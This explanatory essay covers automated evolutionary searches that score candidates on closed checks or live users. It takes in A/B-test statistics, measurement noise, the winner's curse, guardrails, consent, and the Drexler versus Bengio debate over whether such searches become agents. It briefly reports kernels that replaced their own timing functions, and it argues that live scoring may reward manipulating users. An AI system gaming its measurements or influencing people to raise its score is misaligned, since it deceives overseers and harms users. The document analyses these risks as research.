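Measurement can limit even a kernel search. Early in Amazon's search, the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time although agents were queuing for them, because each test reserved a GPU while its code was still compiling elsewhere. After Qu and colleagues moved compilation out of the reserved time and made other fixes, the search scored 3.6 times as many candidates per hour. They conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits such a search more than the number of agents does, but they have not tested this by varying that number.

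Filtering candidates offline reduces the number of live tests needed. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates would help users, and an offline filter passes 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the useless ones. That leaves 4 good and 19 useless candidates, so developers run 23 live tests instead of 100 but lose one good candidate. Qu and colleagues similarly reserved their more demanding correctness check for promising kernels. Only 2.6% of candidates went through it, but these included 95% of those that set a new best time.

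YouTube's automated search usually filters its candidates, but it tuned four reward settings with live tests alone. Wang and colleagues report that in two weeks it found a combination that raised both the local and the site-wide metric, after engineers had tried for several months without success.

### How many observations a small gain needs

For a test with two equal groups, the usual rule is

n = 16σ²/δ²,

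where n is the number of observations in each group, σ is the standard deviation of a single observation and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, show where it comes from. The standard error of the difference between the groups is σ√(2/n), and a result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) gives n = 15.7σ²/δ², which they round up.

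For a click rate of 5%, the variance σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. To detect a relative rise of 0.5%, which is an absolute rise of 0.00025, each group needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.00025², or about 12 million users.

| Comparison | σ | δ | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% click rate, relative rise of 5% | 21.8 points | 0.25 points | 122,000 users |
| 5% click rate, relative rise of 0.5% | 21.8 points | 0.025 points | 12 million users |
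| Kernel speed | 1% | 0.5% | 64 runs |
| Protein yield in small wells | 17% | 10% | 46 wells |

If a kernel takes 100 microseconds, 64 runs take 6.4 milliseconds, not counting setup. Ginkgo's robots made each protein recipe in four wells, which is enough to reliably detect differences of about a third.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, put typical gains on websites at under 1%. On a site with a 5% click rate and 100,000 new visitors a week, detecting a relative rise of 2% would take 760,000 visitors in each group, or about 15 weeks for a single candidate. Selecting candidates by small gains among live users is therefore practical mainly for very large platforms. Even there, candidates compete for users, because a viewer can be in tests of button colours and ranking models at the same time but cannot get two ranking models for the same list.

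### Noise during the search

A kernel that is 0.5% slower than its rival will look faster in 36% of single timed comparisons if timings have a standard deviation of 1%. Averaging 64 runs of each kernel reduces this to 0.2%.

Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, argues that noise acts like the temperature in FunSearch's selection formula, letting worse candidates survive more often. In this theory, the strength of selection grows with the square root of the number of test cases, so doubling the strength takes four times as many cases. When Li tested this on language-model searches for packing and route-planning rules, larger test batches led to better rules after 150 steps in six of seven settings. Li's formula for how good the rules would become was wrong, so the theory is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

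Developers also have to decide whether a search should measure a parent again each time it compares the parent with a new candidate. Doing so doubles the number of measurements. Reusing the old score avoids this, but a parent with a lucky score keeps it and can block better candidates. In Li's simulations, searches that reused scores still did better than those that remeasured, given the same number of measurements. They did no better in an exploratory run with a language model, where the stored scores were badly inflated.

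In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), noise probably affected the choice of winner. The search evolved combinations of small language models that write code and scored each combination on a single run of 25 problems, so one lucky answer added 4 percentage points. When the researchers averaged five runs, scores fell by 5–7%, and the combination that did best on retesting did not come from the search with the highest score.

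Noise does not always do this much damage. *LLEMA* (2025) describes a language-model search for materials with random errors deliberately added to every predicted property. Of 150 materials found this way, 141 still met the requirements in a more accurate quantum-mechanical calculation. The task was to satisfy set limits, which is probably easier under noise than finding the single best material.

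With a fixed number of measurements, a search can either test more candidates or repeat each test more often. Suppose a plate has 312 wells for recipes, and yields from identical wells vary by 17%. The table shows how far the selected recipe's true yield exceeds the average recipe's, assuming that true yields and noise are normally distributed.

| How the wells are used | True yields vary by 20% | True yields vary by 5% |
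|---|---|---|
| 312 recipes, 1 well each | 44% | 4% |
| 78 recipes, 4 wells each | 45% | 6% |
| 6 recipes, 52 wells each | 25% | 6% |

When recipes differ a lot, as they often do early in a search, repeating measurements adds little, and testing only six recipes wastes most of the plate. Repeats help more later, when the remaining recipes are similar. Ginkgo tested 78 recipes in four wells each, which works well in both cases.

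### How picking the winner inflates its score

YouTube's published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.015% for its site-wide metric. If a search tested 100 changes that had no effect, with that precision, the best would appear to gain 0.038% on average (2.51 standard errors), which is similar to the site-wide gains YouTube reported. The best of 10 would appear to gain 0.023%, and the best of 1,000 would appear to gain 0.049%.

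Suppose the changes do have real effects, which vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.015%. The best of 100 will then show a gain of 0.053% on average, but only half of that gain is real.

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. With 100 equally worthless changes, the winner's score is inflated by 0.038% but the regret is zero, because no other choice would have been better.

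In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much scores are inflated in loops where language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score better. Each loop reused one small set of test questions, and Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 others. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. When loops with 16 questions started from instructions that were already good, scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

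These loops used a fixed set of 16 questions, so repeating the test would have given nearly the same inflated score. The score was inflated because the set happened to contain questions that suited the candidate. Testing on new questions would reveal the inflation, just as rerunning an A/B test with new users reveals a lucky result.

Small live tests can exaggerate even more. One published study reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons and other elements raised its click-through rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues tested the same idea on three websites, each with over 2,000 times as many users. They measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. A test as small as the original can reach significance only with a very large measured effect, so a significant result will greatly exaggerate any small true gain.

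Some apparent winners have no benefit. According to Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, the share of tested ideas that succeed is 33% at Microsoft, 10% at Netflix and 8% for Airbnb's search. At a 10% success rate, 1,000 tests would include 100 good ideas, of which 80 would show a significant gain. About 22 of the 900 useless ideas would also show one, so 22% of the apparent winners would be false. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* reports a similar rate of 18 to 25% from 2,766 website experiments.

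Filters also reduce this problem. In the earlier example, the offline filter raised the share of good candidates from 5% to 17%, which would lower the share of live-test winners that are false from 37% to 13%.

### What the remedies cost

Testing the winners again on new users removes the inflation. In the example with 1,000 tests, retesting about 100 apparent winners adds 10% to the number of tests. If the company requires a second significant gain, on average fewer than one of the 22 false winners survives, but the company also loses 16 of the 80 good ones. In a comment on the 2022 paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team accepts clear results immediately and repeats only borderline ones, those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10.

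Retesting also takes time. The button test ran for six weeks on one site and 16 weeks on the other two. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, call large-scale replication prohibitively expensive, and propose correcting the estimates instead. The simplest correction is

corrected gain = measured gain × τ² / (τ² + s²),

where s is the standard error and τ is how much true effects typically vary around zero. With both at 0.015%, the winner's measured gain of 0.053% shrinks to 0.027%, its average true value.

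Shrinking estimates requires no additional users, but estimating τ requires a record of similar experiments. Mudd and colleagues at Meta shrink large effects less so that the correction doesn't hide rare big improvements. They checked their method on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Correcting the first results reduced their average error against the second results by 21%. If all candidates have the same standard error, shrinking doesn't change their order, so it corrects the reported gain but not the choice of winner.

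More caution during the search did not help in Hu and Tang's experiments. Under one rule, the loop picked the candidate that scored best on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, loops using this rule ended 1.6 points less accurate than loops that accepted any apparent improvement, although the difference could be chance. Testing only the first and last instructions on 64 new questions was a better way to check progress. It took a tenth as many evaluations as the search and removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

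### Why developers measure anyway

Offline scores often fail to predict what happens in use. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of lessons from Booking.com, warns that a model's performance is not the same as business performance. At Kuaishou, only 5 of 22 model designs that had done well on public datasets improved results for live users.

Some offline scores are reliable for particular purposes. Pinterest replayed recorded data to predict what would happen if a new model controlled when its system looked for shopping items. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) reports nearly exact predictions for quantities that the model controls directly, such as how often the system looks for items. Other metrics were harder to predict, so Pinterest used the replay to choose settings and made the final decision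 using live tests.

Live tests can also show which offline scores to trust. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, gave groups of customers at the online retailer OTTO recommendations that did well on different offline metrics. They could then see which metrics went with more clicks, purchases and units sold. A search could use those metrics to filter candidates before live tests, until the relationship between the metrics and customer behavior changes.

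Simulators become less useful as a search progresses. Suppose the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of 3% and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1%. Real differences then account for 90% of the variance in the scores. Once the search has found the large improvements, the standard deviation of the remaining gains may be only 0.5%, and real differences then account for just 20%. This is a good reason to measure candidates on real machines when the remaining gains are small, as Google did when it searched for code layouts.

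Some gains can be measured only in live use. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search results over a year and a half raised conversion by a total of 6%. About 20 of them (8%) succeeded, adding an average of 0.3% each. For a company with $1 billion in annual sales, a 0.3% increase is worth $3 million a year. Developers can use a fixed test set to identify such a change, but not to establish that customers will buy more.

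Automation has also made the experiments cheaper to design and run. YouTube's search cost about $20,000 in language-model fees over six months, or about $8 per experiment at roughly 100 experiments a week. Training and running each new ranking model still costs as much as it would for an engineer's idea, so the total cost grows with the number of candidates.

### What still favours closed checks

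More resources cannot always shorten a test. A very large website could quickly collect 12 million users per group, but a short test may fall on an unusual day. In the Norwegian button tests, purchasing changed at weekends and jumped on 11 November, a shopping holiday.

Even well-known companies can have too little traffic to detect small gains reliably. The three button tests had over 7 million users in total, and their combined estimate was a gain of 0.21%. The largest test had only a 39% chance of detecting a gain that small, and the other two had chances of 6% and 7%. Companies with fewer users have to look for larger effects or rely on offline scores.

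Tests on people also create legal risks, since a false sales pitch misinforms customers even if it is only a candidate in a search. Publishing user data is also risky, because people can sometimes be identified from "anonymised" records. Partly for this reason, Kohavi and colleagues published only summary figures from the button tests. They cite AOL, which paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit after releasing "anonymised" search logs. Outsiders can therefore rarely recompute a score that came from a company's users, whereas they could recompute one from a closed check.

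## What limits a search that is tested on the world

Anyone with a spare computer can run an evolutionary search on a closed check without putting other people at risk. The candidates run in a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer where programs cannot reach the network or other files. A bad candidate wastes only computing time. The score comes from fixed code or data, so it gives the search little information about the outside world.

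The user can calculate the most processor time that a search could waste. Georgiev and colleagues gave every scorer a fixed time limit, so the total processor time was proportional to the number of calls to the language model. At 100 seconds per candidate, 10,000 candidates take at most 278 processor-hours. The sandbox is a weaker guarantee, because it works only if someone has built it properly. Some of the kernels that NVIDIA's researchers rejected had replaced the functions that measured their running time, which made their scores invalid but hurt nobody.

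### What each kind of measurement gives up

Timing programs on an isolated machine limits the harm a faulty program can do. The program may crash the machine, but someone can restart it. The search can also avoid using wrong programs to generate new candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), on software that computes with encrypted data, describes a search that returns only correct, high-scoring programs to its database. Physical hardware can still be affected by its surroundings in ways its designers don't expect. Layzell's evolved circuits, for example, picked up radio signals from computers in the same laboratory.

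Every laboratory trial uses up materials, and a bad recipe can damage equipment or injure someone. Safety checks must cover combinations of ingredients as well as each ingredient alone. For example, mixing household bleach and ammonia releases toxic gas, but a program that checked only whether each volume was within its limit would accept the mixture.

In a live trial, people receive the candidate before anyone knows whether it is good. Of the 100 candidates that AgentX tested on Kuaishou's users, 90 did not do well enough for full rollout.

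A live score also carries information about people, though a single number carries very little. If true effects and measurement errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and s, one result provides

½ log₂(1 + τ²/s²)

bits of information about the candidate's true effect. When τ and s are equal, that is half a bit, so 100 trials provide about as much information as six characters of plain text.

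Many searches use far more than the score. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a language-model system at Meta that adjusts live recommenders every three days. On a video service, the system receives statistics on how many videos each source supplies, how often people watch them and how many pass the later stages of ranking. It also keeps the observations, decisions and measured effects of the last three cycles, along with its own written assessments. Such a system can learn a lot about its users even when a single number decides whether a change succeeded.

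### Whether people should be asked

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users for a week to test whether other people's moods affected theirs. Many people objected when the results came out in 2014, because the company had relied on its general terms of use instead of asking the participants.

Defenders of online experiments argue that companies change their products for everyone all the time, and that trying a change on a few people first is more careful. This is a good argument for testing a change that the company would otherwise have launched, but a weaker one for an automated search, because most of the candidates would never have reached anyone without the search.

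Asking for volunteers would solve the consent problem but could bias the score, since volunteers may behave differently from other users. A company can at least use test users to find faults in the search software. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a workflow with human approval steps that ran for eight days on test-user traffic.

### Limits that apply before a trial

Developers use several kinds of limit, and most searches combine them.

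| Limit | What it can stop | What it misses | Does it act before anyone is affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted format | Any action that is not on the list | Bad choices from the list | Yes |
| Validation | Impossible or forbidden candidates | Harm that no rule describes | Yes |
| Traffic cap | One bad candidate reaching many people | Harm that adds up over many trials | No |
| Guardrail metric | A clear worsening of a chosen quantity | Anything nobody measures | Only if recorded data can predict it |
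| Automatic stopping | Long exposure to a large harm | Small or delayed harm | No |
| Human approval | Problems that a reviewer recognises | Effects that people cannot foresee | Only if the review comes first |

CORAL uses a restricted format to keep proposals within allowed limits. The language model can only choose settings from a fixed list or adjust numbers within set ranges. A separate program then moves the proposal to the nearest configuration within the budget. For example, if the budget allows 100 videos per viewer and the model proposes 50, 35 and 25 from three sources, the total is 10 too many. The program takes about 3.3 from each source, leaving about 46.7, 31.7 and 21.7.

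This guarantees the cost, which the program can calculate from the settings, but not that viewers will like the result. In the second round on the video service, the model shifted the budget too aggressively, and an A/B test found no significant effect. After several more cycles, it reached an allocation that raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%.

Validation has the same weakness. The schema in Ginkgo's laboratory could reject a recipe whose ingredients would not fit in the well, but not one that would produce no protein.

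Researchers in safe exploration study how to try new settings without crossing a limit. One method is to keep a margin. Suppose a reactor must stay below 130 °C, and workers turn its dial by up to 2 units from the usual setting. If each unit changes the temperature by at most 1.5 °C, the temperature can rise by at most 3 °C. As long as the usual setting keeps the reactor below 127 °C, none of the variations can cross the limit.

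Another method adds a safety rule to Bayesian optimisation. It allows an experiment x only if

μ(x) + 2σ(x) ≤ limit,

where μ is the predicted temperature and σ is the uncertainty of the prediction. An experiment with a prediction of 124 °C and an uncertainty of 2 °C passes, because the sum is 128 °C. One with a prediction of 122 °C and an uncertainty of 5 °C fails, although its predicted temperature is lower. The rule therefore holds back some of the uncertain experiments that an ordinary search would most like to try.

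Both methods need a known safe starting point and assume that the response does not change too abruptly. A reaction that suddenly runs away above some temperature could break that assumption. The methods are even harder to apply to people, because nobody can state in advance how much a change in a recommender system could harm a viewer.

### Limits that apply once people are involved

Capping each candidate's traffic does not cap how many people the whole search reaches. If each of 100 trials independently draws 1% of users, about 63% of users will take part in at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Using the same 1% every time would spare everyone else, but those people would bear all of the risk. Earlier candidates would also affect their behaviour, making later scores harder to interpret.

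How well guardrail metrics work depends on what enforces them. YouTube's search states one limit in a prompt, where a language model can misjudge it. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement at the Chinese company NetEase, which uses language models to improve the recommender in its gaming-community app. The models propose changes and write code, but fixed programs run the evaluations, read the metrics and apply the guardrails. A candidate that violates a protected metric fails however high its main score is, whereas in Kuaishou's A/B Agent higher sales can outweigh the harm. NetEase applies its rule to recorded data before any live trial, so the rule protects users only from harm that shows up in those data.

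Automatic stopping works best against severe faults. About 2,700 users in each group are enough to detect a candidate that cuts a 5% click rate by a third, compared with the 12 million needed to detect a relative change of 0.5%. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Checking for a significant result ten times, at the usual 5% level, will stop a harmless candidate about 19% of the time unless the developers correct for the repeated checks.

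The decision to end a trial may not depend on whether the candidate causes harm. In YouTube's search, as Wang and colleagues describe it, a language model ranks the candidates once a day, and the software ends the trials of those that have dropped out of the leading group. This frees traffic for better candidates, but a candidate can stay in that group while harming viewers in ways the metrics don't capture.

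People can catch problems that nobody has written a rule for, provided they have time to look. At NetEase, engineers choose which candidates go to A/B tests, and a formal Launch Review meeting decides on full rollout. The search completed 1,586 offline evaluations over several months, and nine Launch Reviews recorded gains among live users. Tencent's NOVA requires human approval only for some tasks, depending partly on operational risk. CORAL applies its changes directly while a person supervises, and Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to gradually replace that supervision. Two of the guardrails they list, feasibility checks and limits on the size of a change, apply to the settings rather than the effect on viewers, so they cannot replace a person who notices an unexpected effect.

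### Mistakes that stay in the system

A search that builds on its winners can also turn one bad measurement into a lasting error. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet". When a lucky score gets a change accepted, the changed code becomes the starting point for later experiments, and its score becomes the score that later changes must beat.

Suppose a search measures its starting version once, then measures 100 worthless changes once each and keeps any that beats the best score so far. On average it will accept about four of them, and the log will show steady progress although nothing has improved. If some of the changes are slightly harmful, the product can get worse while its recorded score rises.

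CORAL can make a related error. It estimates the effect of a change partly by comparing the days before it with the days after. With a three-day cycle, one period may include a weekend and the next may not, so the model can mistake a difference between days of the week for an effect of its decision. The mistaken result then stays in its memory for three cycles. A simultaneous A/B test avoids this problem, and CORAL uses one where available.

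*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends fixing the tasks, budgets and evaluation protocol for each round, and requiring independent evidence before accepting a candidate. It also recommends "canary" rollouts, small first releases meant to reveal faults early. But a few successes are weak evidence. In one *RecSys Factory* case, a change came out ahead in all 20 variations the developers tried, yet the 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 83.9%, so it could still fail in nearly one variation in six.

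### Drexler's case that the search remains a tool

These limits treat the search as a tool that can malfunction. Some researchers worry that a system that acts on the world, measures the result and acts again is becoming an agent, one that pursues its own goals. If so, limiting individual candidates may not be enough.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the best-developed argument that such systems can remain tools. Drexler expects very capable AI to take the form of services, each with a task of limited scope and duration, rather than a single agent with broad goals. He argues that improving a system for a limited task is itself a limited task and does not require open-ended action in the world.

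He also argues that strong optimisation makes systems safer in one respect, because well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Time spent on anything outside the task lowers performance, so selection removes it.

One of Drexler's examples closely resembles evolutionary search. A design service generates candidates, simulates them, scores them and stores useful results. No component is assigned to improve itself or to bring about a particular state of the world. The whole system may still tend to acquire resources or preserve itself, because components that do so stay in use. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and says that treating them as a will would be like attributing a will to an economy.

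CORAL fits this description well. Its steps run in a fixed order, with about ten language-model calls per cycle on the video service. The model can only propose settings from the permitted range. On this view, replacing a simulator with live users changes where the score comes from but gives no component a new goal.

Drexler does not go that far. His design service scores candidates by simulation, and his argument that fast automated research need not sacrifice safety excludes applications that act directly on the world. He accepts that no sharp line separates agents from other systems, and that services working together could develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

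He also points out that optimising advice for its results rewards persuading people to follow it, a problem that applies directly to live scores. Suppose advice A is worth 10 points to anyone who follows it, and half of people do, while advice B is worth 7 and 90% follow it. B has the better total result, averaging 6.3 points per person against 5 for A. He proposes judging advice by its value if followed, which favours A and does not reward persuasion. A search tested on users cannot easily do this, because results are available only for users who accept a recommendation, and those users may differ from the rest.

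### The case that feedback creates an agent

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, instead describe agency as a combination of the ability to act on the world, a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence. Pursuing a goal also requires a lasting internal state that keeps track of it.

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, "Scientist AI", which builds theories to explain data and uses them to estimate probabilities. It trains on a fixed set of data, so no action in the world can improve its training score. It also starts afresh with each question. They point out that feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question would turn it into an agent, even though the model itself had not changed.

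CORAL works similarly. Each new prompt includes its past decisions, their measured effects, and an instruction to increase engagement. AgentX goes further. According to *AgentX*, the system uses records of past experiments to rewrite its language-model agents' instructions, and accepts a revision only after comparing the old and new versions on the same past cases.

Bengio and colleagues say that the worst risks require all three elements, and that a narrow agent might be safe if it can act only within its speciality, such as by operating a robot for drug discovery. A recommender's budget controller is narrow in the same way, although its actions affect many more people.

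Scientist AI is also a proposed way to do science without an agent. It would suggest the experiments that best distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry them out or simulate them. Before each experiment, a second copy would act as a guardrail, estimating the chance of harm and rejecting the experiment if the estimate was above a set limit. If two theories are equally plausible, and one gives a 20% chance of harm and the other none, the estimate is 10%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would reject the experiment. A system that had settled on the second theory would have estimated no chance of harm. Ginkgo's search, by contrast, looked for cheap recipes rather than the most informative experiments.

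This argument does not require a component that plans to influence anyone. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments on hidden incentives, selection alone favoured learners that changed their environment to their own advantage. Bengio and colleagues do not apply their argument to evolutionary search, but in such a search, selection on real outcomes can supply the preference and the stored history can supply the lasting state.

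### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides differ most clearly over which behaviour optimisation removes. Drexler's argument that selection eliminates off-task behaviour is strong for a closed check, where influencing people cannot raise the score. When candidates are tested on live users, changing those users' habits may be an effective way to raise the score. If so, influence is part of the task as scored, and stronger optimisation would favour it. A narrow output limits how a candidate can influence people, but influence that raises the score is still rewarded.

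An experiment could test whether this happens by running two searches with the same candidate format, score and number of trials. In the first, each line of candidates would keep the same group of users. In the second, the groups would rotate, as in context swapping, so that no candidate could benefit from having changed its users. Afterwards, everyone would return to the old version, and the researchers would compare how far users' behaviour had shifted under candidates with equal scores.

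If the shifts were larger in the first search, selection would be rewarding influence. Finding no difference in a large test would support the view that the search remains a tool. Rerunning both searches without memory of earlier trials would show how much the memory adds.

CORAL's short memory might weaken the effect. If a change builds a habit over several months, the resulting engagement appears long after the change has left the memory, and the model may credit it to a later decision. A longer memory would help such a system find improvements that take time to work, but it would also make slow manipulation easier to reward.

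Drexler could accept a positive result but call it a tropism rather than the pursuit of a goal. To tell the two apart, researchers could block the route by which the candidates influenced people, for example by removing one setting from the menu. Blind selection would have to find another route by trial and error. If the system switched to another route much faster than a new search with the same permitted settings could find one, that would be evidence that it had learned to seek influence itself. Closing off one route at a time would then be a poor way to control it.
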